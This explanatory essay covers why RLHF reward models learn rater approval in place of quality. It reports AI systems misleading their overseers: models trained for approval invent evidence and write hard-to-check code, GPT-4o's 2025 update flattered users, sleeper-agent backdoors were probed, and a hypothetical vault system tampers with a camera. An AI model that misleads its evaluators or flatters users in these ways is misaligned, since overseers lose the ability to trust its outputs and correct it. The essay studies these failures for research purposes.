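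The raters behind those rejected labels may have made careless mistakes, or the two responses may have been so close that either choice was defensible. The researchers favour these explanations, and attribute part of the resistance to noisy and ambiguous entries. Some raters may also have been fooled where both models were right, in which case the errors would include conflict cases with the wrong label. Or the rater may have been right and both models wrong. The reward model did have weaknesses, since rewriting responses in a more positive tone often increased its disagreement with the human labels.

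Agreement between two models does not show that their judgments are correct, because they may rely on the same cues. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) had language models judge whether summaries were supported by their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters on the same benchmark. Yet a smaller model trained for the task matched the human verdicts better than the language models did. Gehrmann concludes that the two models rely on similar features. A model that relabels preference data may therefore replace the raters' shared mistakes with its own.

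### Does disagreement between raters mark conflict cases?

If reference judgements are expensive, a developer might save them for comparisons on which raters disagree. The study by Hosking and colleagues offers some support for this. Its raters agreed least about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and most about refusals, at 0.94. Refusals are easy to see, but finding a factual error takes work, and raters who do different amounts of work will reach different verdicts.

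Whether disagreement helps depends on how many raters recognize the bad output. Suppose five raters judge each comparison in the earlier example, with its 900 agreeing cases, 100 conflict cases and 5% of labels flipped at random. The developer sends every split vote to an expert.

| Raters | Split votes among agreeing cases | Split votes among conflict cases | Conflict cases as a share of all split votes |
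|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fooled | 204 | 23 | 10% |
| One rater in five careful | 204 | 73 | 26% |

Disagreement among raters is a useful sign of errors only when some raters can catch them. With one careful rater in five, the split votes contain conflict cases at more than twice the rate of the whole dataset. If everyone is fooled, the split votes come only from random slips, and the developer would do just as well by picking comparisons at random. The experts would never see 77 of the 100 conflict cases, because all five raters chose the same wrong answer.

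Shared working conditions could produce the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material might change what raters reward, for instance by making them favour responses that offer immediate emotional support. If the same conditions pushed most raters in the same direction, the effect would not average out as random errors do, and quality checks based on agreement between raters would not detect it. They propose a plan for testing this hypothesis but present no data of their own.

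Raters can also disagree without either being wrong. Two raters may both understand a pair of jokes and find different ones funny. An expert who reviewed those split votes would only add another opinion, because there is no error to find.

### Reducing a single cue

Developers have had more success with particular cues, such as length, formatting and flattery. None of these correlates perfectly with approval, since short, plain or blunt answers sometimes win. In HH-RLHF, for example, the more agreeable response won 35.5% of the comparisons graded by Bhattacharjee and colleagues and the less agreeable one won 24.9%, with the rest tied on agreeableness. Developers can use such counterexamples to measure how far a reward model exaggerates a cue and to correct the exaggeration.

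Ordinary training on human labels can partly separate the two. Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher than text with otherwise the same features. After training, the gap was 0.81 points. The raters evidently cared less about eloquence than the model's earlier training data had implied.

Other corrections target a cue directly. Developers can balance the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, penalize length, or use an architecture such as ODIN, which gives length and quality separate parts of the reward model. All of these require somebody to name the cue first. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes Crome, a method that avoids this by naming the features that *should* matter instead.

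Crome divides the features of an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ into two groups. *Causal attributes*, written $C(A)$, determine how good the answer is, and the examples include factuality and relevance. *Spurious attributes*, such as length and formatting, go along with preferred answers in the data without making them better. The method assumes that the true reward $R^*$ depends only on the question and the causal attributes:

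$$R^*(Q, A) = f^*(Q, C(A))$$

If an answer's length or layout changes but its causal attributes don't, its reward should therefore stay the same. There may be many spurious attributes, but Crome doesn't need a list of them.

Srivastava and colleagues first ask a language model, which they call an oracle, to identify the causal attributes for the task. A language model then rewrites existing answers to change one of these attributes and as little else as possible. Suppose a user asks why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the answer correctly gives lower air pressure as the cause. To degrade the answer's factuality, the model might change the cause to the cold. The pair enters the training data with the original labelled as better. The method can also start from a poor answer, improve it and label the new version as better. These pairs train the reward model to respond to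 the attribute that changed.

Rewriting often changes other things too. An answer with more facts may also be longer, so the reward model could still learn to favour length. To counter this, Crome creates a second kind of pair by attaching the two answers about boiling water to an unrelated question, such as how to prune a rose. Neither answer helps with that question, so the method labels the pair a tie. The training target for a tie is a predicted probability of 0.5, which the Bradley-Terry formula gives only when both answers have the same score. If the reward model favours one answer for its length or polish, the loss increases.

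Crome then trains a baseline reward model on the original preferences and keeps only the new pairs that this model gets wrong or is unsure about. This form of error-based detection can work here because the labels on the new pairs come from how Crome built them, not from raters. Finally, Crome trains a new reward model on the original data and the remaining pairs together.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% over standard methods on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The gains reached 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning. Crome was also better at picking the best of several candidate answers, including on a set of school mathematics problems. This improvement held as the number of candidates grew, even though a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates because of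 some unusual feature.

Crome handles unknown cues well. Its weak point is its reliance on a list of causal attributes and on the language model that rewrites answers to change those attributes. Factuality is an uncontroversial attribute, but the model can only correct or damage facts it has learned. If it has learned a popular misconception that the raters also hold, its "upgraded" answer may contain the misconception, and the label will train the reward model to prefer that answer. The training data also keeps the original comparisons, with the raters' choices unchanged.

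### Which attributes count as genuine?

Srivastava and colleagues distinguish causal from spurious attributes partly by stability. They assume that a causal attribute's link to reward would stay the same if different people labelled the data, while a spurious attribute's link might change. This is a reasonable way to catch the quirks of one group of raters. But if nearly everyone trusts a confident tone, confidence will still be linked to approval when the raters change, so it would look causal by this test.

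*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) moves the definition even closer to approval. Its method, CausalRM, splits a reward model's internal representation of a response into a causal and a non-causal part, and uses only the causal part to compute the score. Training encourages the causal part to contain just enough information to predict which response the human preferred. At the same time, a second predictor learns to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part the information that helps it do so.

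Yang and colleagues name length and sycophancy as examples of non-causal features, and report that CausalRM made their reward model less sensitive to both. But the training objective doesn't require this. If flattery helps predict which response the human preferred, the objective favours keeping it in the causal part and removing it from the non-causal part. CausalRM can discard features that a reward model picked up without much support from the labels, but its objective doesn't favour discarding the raters' own biases, because they shape the preferences it is trained to predict.

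Ng and colleagues give the clearest account of when such a separation is possible, proving two theorems about *identifiability*. A hidden factor is identifiable if no other account of it fits the same data equally well.

Their first theorem covers a cue that the developer can name and measure, such as length. It divides the hidden factors behind a response into those statistically related to the cue and those independent of it. If changes in the cue have a rich enough effect on the related factors, the data determine the independent group. A reward model can then use only that group, which removes the influence of length but may also remove aspects of quality. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so the model would ignore thoroughness even when it makes an answer better.

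The second theorem does not require a named cue. It uses differences between raters instead. Rater $k$ responds to some subset of the hidden factors, and her score is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $Z_{A_k}$ is the set of factors she responds to and $W^{(k)}$ holds the weights she gives them. The theorem assumes that the distribution of her scores determines its own parameters, as a normal distribution does. The outputs must also vary enough to cover every factor, and the raters must weigh the factors in enough different ways that no combination of factors always cancels out. Under these assumptions, the data determine the group of factors that *all* the raters share, but only up to a reversible transformation, so the method recovers the information in the group without necessarily separating the individual factors.

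If one rater responds to accuracy, relevance and length, and another to accuracy, relevance and tone, the factors they share are accuracy and relevance, which is the desired result. To guarantee this in general, Ng and colleagues also require that every rater respond to every genuine factor and that no spurious factor influence every rater.

Now suppose that neither rater can check the facts and both trust a confident tone. The shared factors are then relevance and confidence. Accuracy drops out because neither rater responded to it, and confidence is counted as genuine. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that "any spurious factor unanimously considered would be indistinguishable from a true causal one". Their theorem identifies bias through disagreement among raters about what matters, so it cannot detect a bias that all raters share.

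Because both conditions refer to every rater, a single exception can change which factors count as shared. In theory, one rater who ignores confidence is enough to exclude it, even if all the others fall for it, and one rater who never checks facts is enough to exclude accuracy. In the earlier example with one careful rater in five, the method would discard the careful raters' knowledge as a personal quirk because the rest do not share it.

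The theorem also requires data on which rater gave which score, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that available RLHF datasets do not reliably include rater identities. Ng and colleagues built and tested their practical method for the case where the developer can already name the cue.

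## What happens to the gap when a model is trained for approval?

A preference dataset contains outputs from particular models at one point in their development. Training a policy on a reward learned from that data changes the policy's outputs, and so changes what raters will compare next.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a hard question. Ten are correct and convincing, 30 are correct but unconvincing, 10 are wrong but convincing, and 50 are wrong and unconvincing. The rater cannot check the facts and approves of the convincing ones. Training then makes each convincing answer more likely relative to the unconvincing ones, by a factor of 4 for light training and 16 for heavy training. After light training, the four kinds of answer have weights of 40, 30, 40 and 50, so a quarter of the answers are now wrong but convincing.

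| Training | Answers that are correct | Answers the rater approves | Wrong answers the rater approves | Pairs that are conflict cases | Pairs with one right and one wrong answer, both convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 20% | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| Light | 44% | 50% | 44% | 9% | 13% |
| Heavy | 48% | 80% | 76% | 6% | 32% |

Training for approval raises correctness by eight points here, because convincing answers are right slightly more often than unconvincing ones. But approval quadruples, and the rater now accepts most of the remaining errors. The model only had to produce more of the convincing answers it was already giving, without learning a new way to mislead anyone.

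Conflict cases, which pair a convincing wrong answer with an unconvincing correct one, become more common at first. They then decline because the trained model rarely gives unconvincing answers. Pairs of convincing answers replace them, and a rater who cannot check the facts can only guess which is better, so the labels become random. If the developer instead compares each new answer with one from the original model, the share of conflict cases keeps growing, from 6% to 9% and then 13%.

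Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changed helped Ziegler and colleagues' summariser, whose reward model had wrongly predicted what raters wanted. But when the raters themselves are mistaken about which output is better, fresh comparisons add more labels that favour the worse one.

### Overoptimisation of the reward model

Heavy training can also widen the gap between the reward model and the raters, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers. This is usually called *overoptimisation*, and Gao and colleagues (2022) devoted a study to it.

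Developers can detect overoptimisation by collecting new ratings, because approval falls as the reward model's score rises. In the example of the 100 answers, approval and the score rise together, so new ratings would make the model appear to be improving steadily. Detecting the gap between approval and quality there requires measuring quality separately.

### An experiment with checkable answers

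Wen and colleagues made that measurement in 2024, on two tasks with reference judgements. The first used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. The researchers kept two options per question, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and asked the model to pick one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

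The models were small ones with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. After teaching them to imitate example answers, the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on three different stand-ins for human approval:

- The task-specific reward for QuALITY came from a reward model that predicted people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments.
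- The general reward for QuALITY came from a reward model trained on users' votes in Chatbot Arena.
- The reward for APPS was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

The programming reward imitates people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts. The full test suite correlated at only 0.49.

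To measure real approval, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage available. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the original or the trained model, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. Each task used 250 questions.

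| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. The false positive rate, in the last column, covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it did not rise merely because the trained model failed on different questions. With the task-specific reward, readers choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

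The evaluators worked at least as hard when judging the trained model's outputs. Readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model's outputs, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

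Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained one did so more persuasively. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes.

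The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. In one example, its program passed all the evaluator-written tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full suite. That program was clearly laid out, and its error was easy to find.

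### The oracle reward and the failed probe

Reinforcement learning might make models more persuasive whatever the reward. Wen and colleagues tested this by training on the oracle reward instead, which gave a model a point only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the approval rewards.

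The reading model in this control gave poor explanations, because its reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Its answers got better without looking better, which is the reverse of the main result. A developer choosing between the two models by evaluator approval could have picked the wrong one.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, could detect the misleading outputs. They compared the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, then used the difference as a direction along which to score each program. They also trained a small neural network on the activations and kept the best result from many settings.

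Probing scored 99.3% on a *sleeper agent*, a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Random guessing would score 50%, and perfect separation would score 100%. On the model trained for approval, probing did little better than guessing.

The probe may have worked on the sleeper agent because that model had two distinct modes of behaviour and the probe detected the switch between them. A model trained for approval may produce its right and wrong programs in the same way. The wrong ones would then mislead people even though the model never represented them as wrong, so a detector of deliberate deception would have nothing to detect. The experiment does not establish this explanation, but it shows that a detector's success on an artificially deceptive model is weak evidence that it will work on a model that became misleading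 through its reward.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task and did not vary the evaluators' skill. They also collected only right-or-wrong judgments. More detailed feedback, such as marking the sentence or line that contains the error, might have been more reliable.

### Was the experiment a fair test?

A more serious challenge came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts. They had planned to build on the experiment but became suspicious when the models they trained settled on one letter, either A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The released starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

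They traced this to the training code for QuALITY, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information for the policy to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so they rewarded the policy without being able to tell whether its answer was right.

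Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward. With roughly the original setup, the training reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

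The change of model alone might have caused this, so they also ran the new setup with the original shortened stories and uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the full story, but the original decline seems to have depended partly on the older model or how it was prompted.

The programming task has a milder version of the same defect. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit in the code, which also capped the model's programs at 384 tokens. That cap may have encouraged dense code, which was one reason the trained model's programs were hard to judge. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment.

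Wen and colleagues said that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also lack the time to check a long text. That is true of many evaluators, but the original paper presents the setup as standard practice and does not mention these restrictions. A developer who found that a reward model had never received the text it was scoring would normally treat that as a bug.

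Chandna and colleagues' critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size. It weakens Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained much less. Those people had the passages, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study or find anything that changes those verdicts. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

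Both experiments also fit the distinction between cases where approval and quality agree and cases where they conflict. A reward model without the story can score an argument only by how it sounds, so a policy can improve its score without improving its answers. When the reward model has the story, correct answers are easier to support, and training for approval also raises quality. How much the gap widens depends on how much of the relevant evidence the judge can use.

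### When does training amplify agreement?

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation should make sycophancy worse. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and a response either endorses or corrects it. They then ask how the share of endorsements changes with training.

Their starting point is the reward with a penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used. If training finds the best possible policy for that reward, the policy has a simple form:

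$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}$$

As before, $\rho$ is the original model and $r$ is the reward. $k$ measures how hard training pushes towards reward, and equals $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty in the earlier formula. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for our $k$.) Dividing by $Z_k$, the average of $e^{kr}$ over the original model's responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, as in the example of the 100 answers.

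Now let $g$ be 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The first theorem gives the change in how often the model endorses it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\rho}\left(g,\, e^{k r}\right)}{Z_k}$$

The covariance is positive when endorsements tend to have a higher value of $e^{kr}$ than corrections among the *original* model's responses. Sycophancy increases in exactly that case. Since $g$ has only two values, the right-hand side becomes

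$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_k}$$

where $p$ is the original share of endorsements, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{kr}$ among endorsements and corrections.

Suppose that the original model endorses a false belief 30% of the time and that raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 56% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this slight preference into a score difference of 0.24. With $k = 5$, $m_1$ is $e^{1.2} \approx 3.32$, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z_k$ is about 1.70. The endorsement rate therefore rises by $0.21 \times 2.32 / 1.70 \approx 0.29$, from 30% to 59%. With $k = 10$, the same slight preference raises it to 83%.

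By the same calculation, if raters instead prefer corrections by 56 to 44, training with $k = 5$ reduces endorsements from 30% to 11%. If the original model endorses the belief only 1% of the time, a preference for endorsements raises that to just 3%, because there are so few endorsements to amplify.

These examples give every endorsement the same score, but real scores vary, and strong optimisation depends heavily on the highest ones. Suppose all endorsements score 1, while one correction in ten scores 3 and the rest score 0. Endorsements have the higher average, so light training makes them more common. At $k = 2$, the rare high-scoring corrections outweigh everything else, and endorsements decline. If the rare high scores went to endorsements instead, endorsements could decline under light training and increase under heavier training. The result of a small trial with light training therefore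 may not hold under heavier training.

### From raters' choices to the reward

The formulas take the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues then ask which feature of the raters' choices makes the average reward higher for endorsements. Only *mixed pairs*, which set an endorsement $y_1$ against a correction $y_0$, can contribute to the difference. They summarise these pairs in a *mixed-pair bias statistic*, written here for the Bradley-Terry formula:

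$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

$B(x)$ is the average log-odds that raters choose the endorsement. If raters make enough choices and those choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, endorsements have the higher average reward exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. If the formula fits only approximately, the conclusion still holds when $B(x)$ is large enough compared with the error.

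Counting wins can give the wrong answer about whether light training will increase endorsements. Suppose nine in ten endorsements beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Endorsements win about 54% of mixed pairs, yet $B(x)$ is about $-0.09$, because the formula gives a very low score to the one that nearly always loses. Light training would then reduce endorsements even though raters choose them more often than not.

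The statistic measures a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive both for a prompt that asserts a claim and for one that denies it. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of a debate would not remove this preference, because a reward model could still learn from the balanced data to reward agreement with the user.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might have such a preference because they find supportive answers more pleasant, even when they do not share the belief, or because they hold the same misconception as the user. If shared misconceptions matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this conjecture, but it would give developers a reason to have someone other than the user judge answers to a contested claim.

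### How often do reward models favour the false belief?

To measure the preference in practice, Shapira and colleagues took questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer while claiming to be unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was certain. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the responses with three public reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

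On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses that supported the user had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

In the other 60% to 70% of cases, therefore, the average reward favoured correcting the user. A reward model that had learned only to reward agreement would not produce these scores, so the learned reward is not completely confounded with agreement. But like the counterexamples in Chatbot Arena, these cases only help distinguish approval from agreement, and they don't show whether approval differs from quality.

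The percentages depend on how the researchers produced the responses. The instruction to support the user may also have made the tone warmer or more assertive, and a reward model might have rewarded that tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and say they did not control for length or sentiment. They also used equal numbers of endorsements and corrections, whereas a real policy may rarely produce one or the other. Larger proprietary reward models might behave differently.

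### Choosing the best of many responses

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the preference they had measured predicts the effects of optimisation. They used *best-of-N* selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing N applies more optimisation pressure without changing the model.

In an extreme case, every response that endorses a false belief scores above every response that corrects it. If a model endorses the belief 30% of the time and the highest-scoring of four responses is selected, that response is a correction only when all four are corrections, which happens about 24% of the time. Selection therefore raises the endorsement rate from 30% to about 76%. If every correction instead scores above every endorsement, the rate falls below 1%.

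The researchers split the prompts by whether endorsements or corrections had the higher average reward, then generated new responses with a different model. As N grew, the winning response endorsed the false belief more often on prompts where endorsements had the higher average and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. A result like this was likely, because the same reward models both sorted the prompts and chose the winners. It is still useful because it shows that the preference carried over to responses a different model wrote without instructions to agree or correct.

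They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. This result comes from a single pair of models and supports the general direction more than the details of the theory, which assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

The theory suggests correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. In the example with 56 out of 100 raters, a penalty of 0.24 cancels the raters' preference and leaves endorsements at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not test it in training.

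The penalty requires a way to detect agreement, and it must apply only when the user is wrong, because otherwise it would also punish the model for confirming true beliefs. Somebody therefore has to judge which beliefs are false, and raters' choices could not be trusted to provide that information.

### GPT-4o's update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem outside the laboratory when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The company published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. According to the second, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

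In the first account, the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the second, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The other changes concerned memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

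Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. The episode is consistent with their conjecture but does not test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results for any single change. It does support the distinction Chandna and colleagues draw between feedback from paid annotators and feedback from users. They hold user feedback responsible for misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

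Before the release, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
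| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model behaved as its designers intended | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |

The A/B tests could not have exposed the problem with any number of users, because they and the new reward signal were based on much the same kind of judgement from much the same people. A model trained to please users should therefore have done well in the tests. The offline evaluations measured aspects of quality, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

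Of the three, only the expert testers separated approval from quality. They were experienced model designers who judged the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Their signal was faint. Sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers, released the model because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

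User feedback did help OpenAI discover the problem after the release. OpenAI says it spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It does not say which signal was decisive. People may judge a model differently after several days of conversation, or after seeing what it has told others, than when they press a button under one pleasing reply. OpenAI made a related point in its first account, saying it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

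On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let some users try models earlier, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good.

Another announced change was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could correct for flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But long-term satisfaction still measures approval, and a user who never discovers that the advice was bad may remain satisfied with it.

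## Does a model trained on ratings learn quality or approval?

A model can earn high ratings by learning what makes an answer good or by learning what raters will accept. Developers can't tell from ratings which it has learned, because the two kinds of model differ only on questions the raters get wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies this problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences and predicts what the security camera will show for any sequence of actions. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would approve.

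Some of these plans may be too complicated for people to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, also produces a reassuring video. But a system that predicts this video correctly must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a *reporter*, a second part that uses that computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

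Developers can only train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including its clumsy attempts at tampering. At least two reporters would answer all of these questions correctly:

- The *honest reporter* translates the predictor's internal picture into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country".
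- The *evaluation simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator have the same loss, so the training data don't favor either. Their answers differ when a stronger AI runs the vault and finds a form of tampering that people can't detect. The honest reporter then answers that the diamond is gone, while the evaluation simulator answers that it is safe. If the system searches for plans that get a good answer from the simulator, it is again searching for plans that fool people.

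An evaluation simulator can reason from the video as a person would, and ignore whatever else the predictor has inferred, without aiming to please people.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the honest reporter, because the predictor has already inferred what happened and translating that may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method if they can describe a plausible way it fails. Their argument shows that the data can't rule out the simulator, but not how often training would produce one.

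### How many mistakes can the labels contain?

The two reporters have equal loss only if every label is correct. If a person labels even one fake diamond as the real one during training, the simulator reproduces the mistake and the honest reporter does not, so the simulator has the lower loss.

In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues explain why they still don't regard mistakes as the main obstacle. A learning method has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If this bias favoured the honest reporter, training could tolerate a few mistakes. Suppose training adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, and the simulator's penalty is 10 points higher than the honest reporter's. If each mistaken label adds 2 points to the honest reporter's loss, training still favours the honest reporter after four mistakes but favours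 the simulator after six.

The appendix also suggests ways to reduce mistakes. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, which would remove arbitrary differences between people's answers from the loss. They could train an AI critic to point out how a judgement might be wrong, so that people withhold doubtful labels. They could also use methods that need less data. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, whereas a billion examples would require a rate of around one in a billion.

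Another proposal requires some questions on which the two reporters would answer differently. Developers could use these questions to measure which training examples push the model most towards the simulator's answers, then discard those examples or relabel them more carefully. This resembles error-based shortcut detection, but it doesn't define an error as a disagreement with the label.

This could work if a handful of mistakes decide the outcome, but preference data probably aren't that clean. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, the fooled raters' labels make up a tenth of the data and all follow the same pattern, so they wouldn't look like outliers.

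### What follows if raters make predictable mistakes?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the argument as theorems. They represent the training environment as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which, with special nodes for the model's decision and its reward. The model observes some of the variables and answers a question about another, $Y$, such as whether a program is correct. An evaluator forms its own answer, $E$. The reward is 1 if the model's answer matches $E$ and 0 otherwise.

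Their first theorem uses three terms:

- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the model considers most probable. An honest answer can therefore be wrong.
- A model is *robustly capable* in training if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every set of conditions that training covers.
- An evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, on some training question, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth, given what the model observes.

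In symbols, with $Q$ for the question and $o$ for the model's observations, a learnable mistake means that

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid Q, o) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid Q, o)$$

The theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest and acts as an evaluation simulator.

Suppose a program contains a subtle bug, but 80% of the engineers who might evaluate it would call it correct. A model that answers "correct" scores 0.8 on average, and one that answers "faulty" scores 0.2. A robustly capable model must therefore answer "correct". To show that this answer is dishonest, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, which implies that a sufficiently capable model has an accurate picture of its environment. If its observations are enough to determine the truth, the model's best guess is that the program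 is faulty, but it answers "correct" because that scores higher.

The definition depends on the evaluator's most probable answer. If the bug fooled only 40% of engineers, "faulty" would earn 0.6 on average, more than the dishonest answer. Random slips don't count as learnable mistakes for the same reason. If every engineer finds the bug but 5% press the wrong button, "faulty" still earns 0.95. But if four engineers in five share a blind spot, the honest answer earns less than the dishonest one, even if the fifth engineer is careful, unless the model can tell which engineer will judge its answer.

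This theorem matches the earlier example in which raters are fooled in 100 of 1,000 comparisons. A learner that fits those labels as well as possible has to learn approval.

The proof covers only the conditions in training, which is less than the term "evaluation simulator" suggests. It shows that a robustly capable model must copy the mistakes that raters predictably made in those conditions. But it doesn't rule out a model that copies raters' trust in a confident tone, for instance, and still answers honestly on a new kind of question where raters would make some other mistake.

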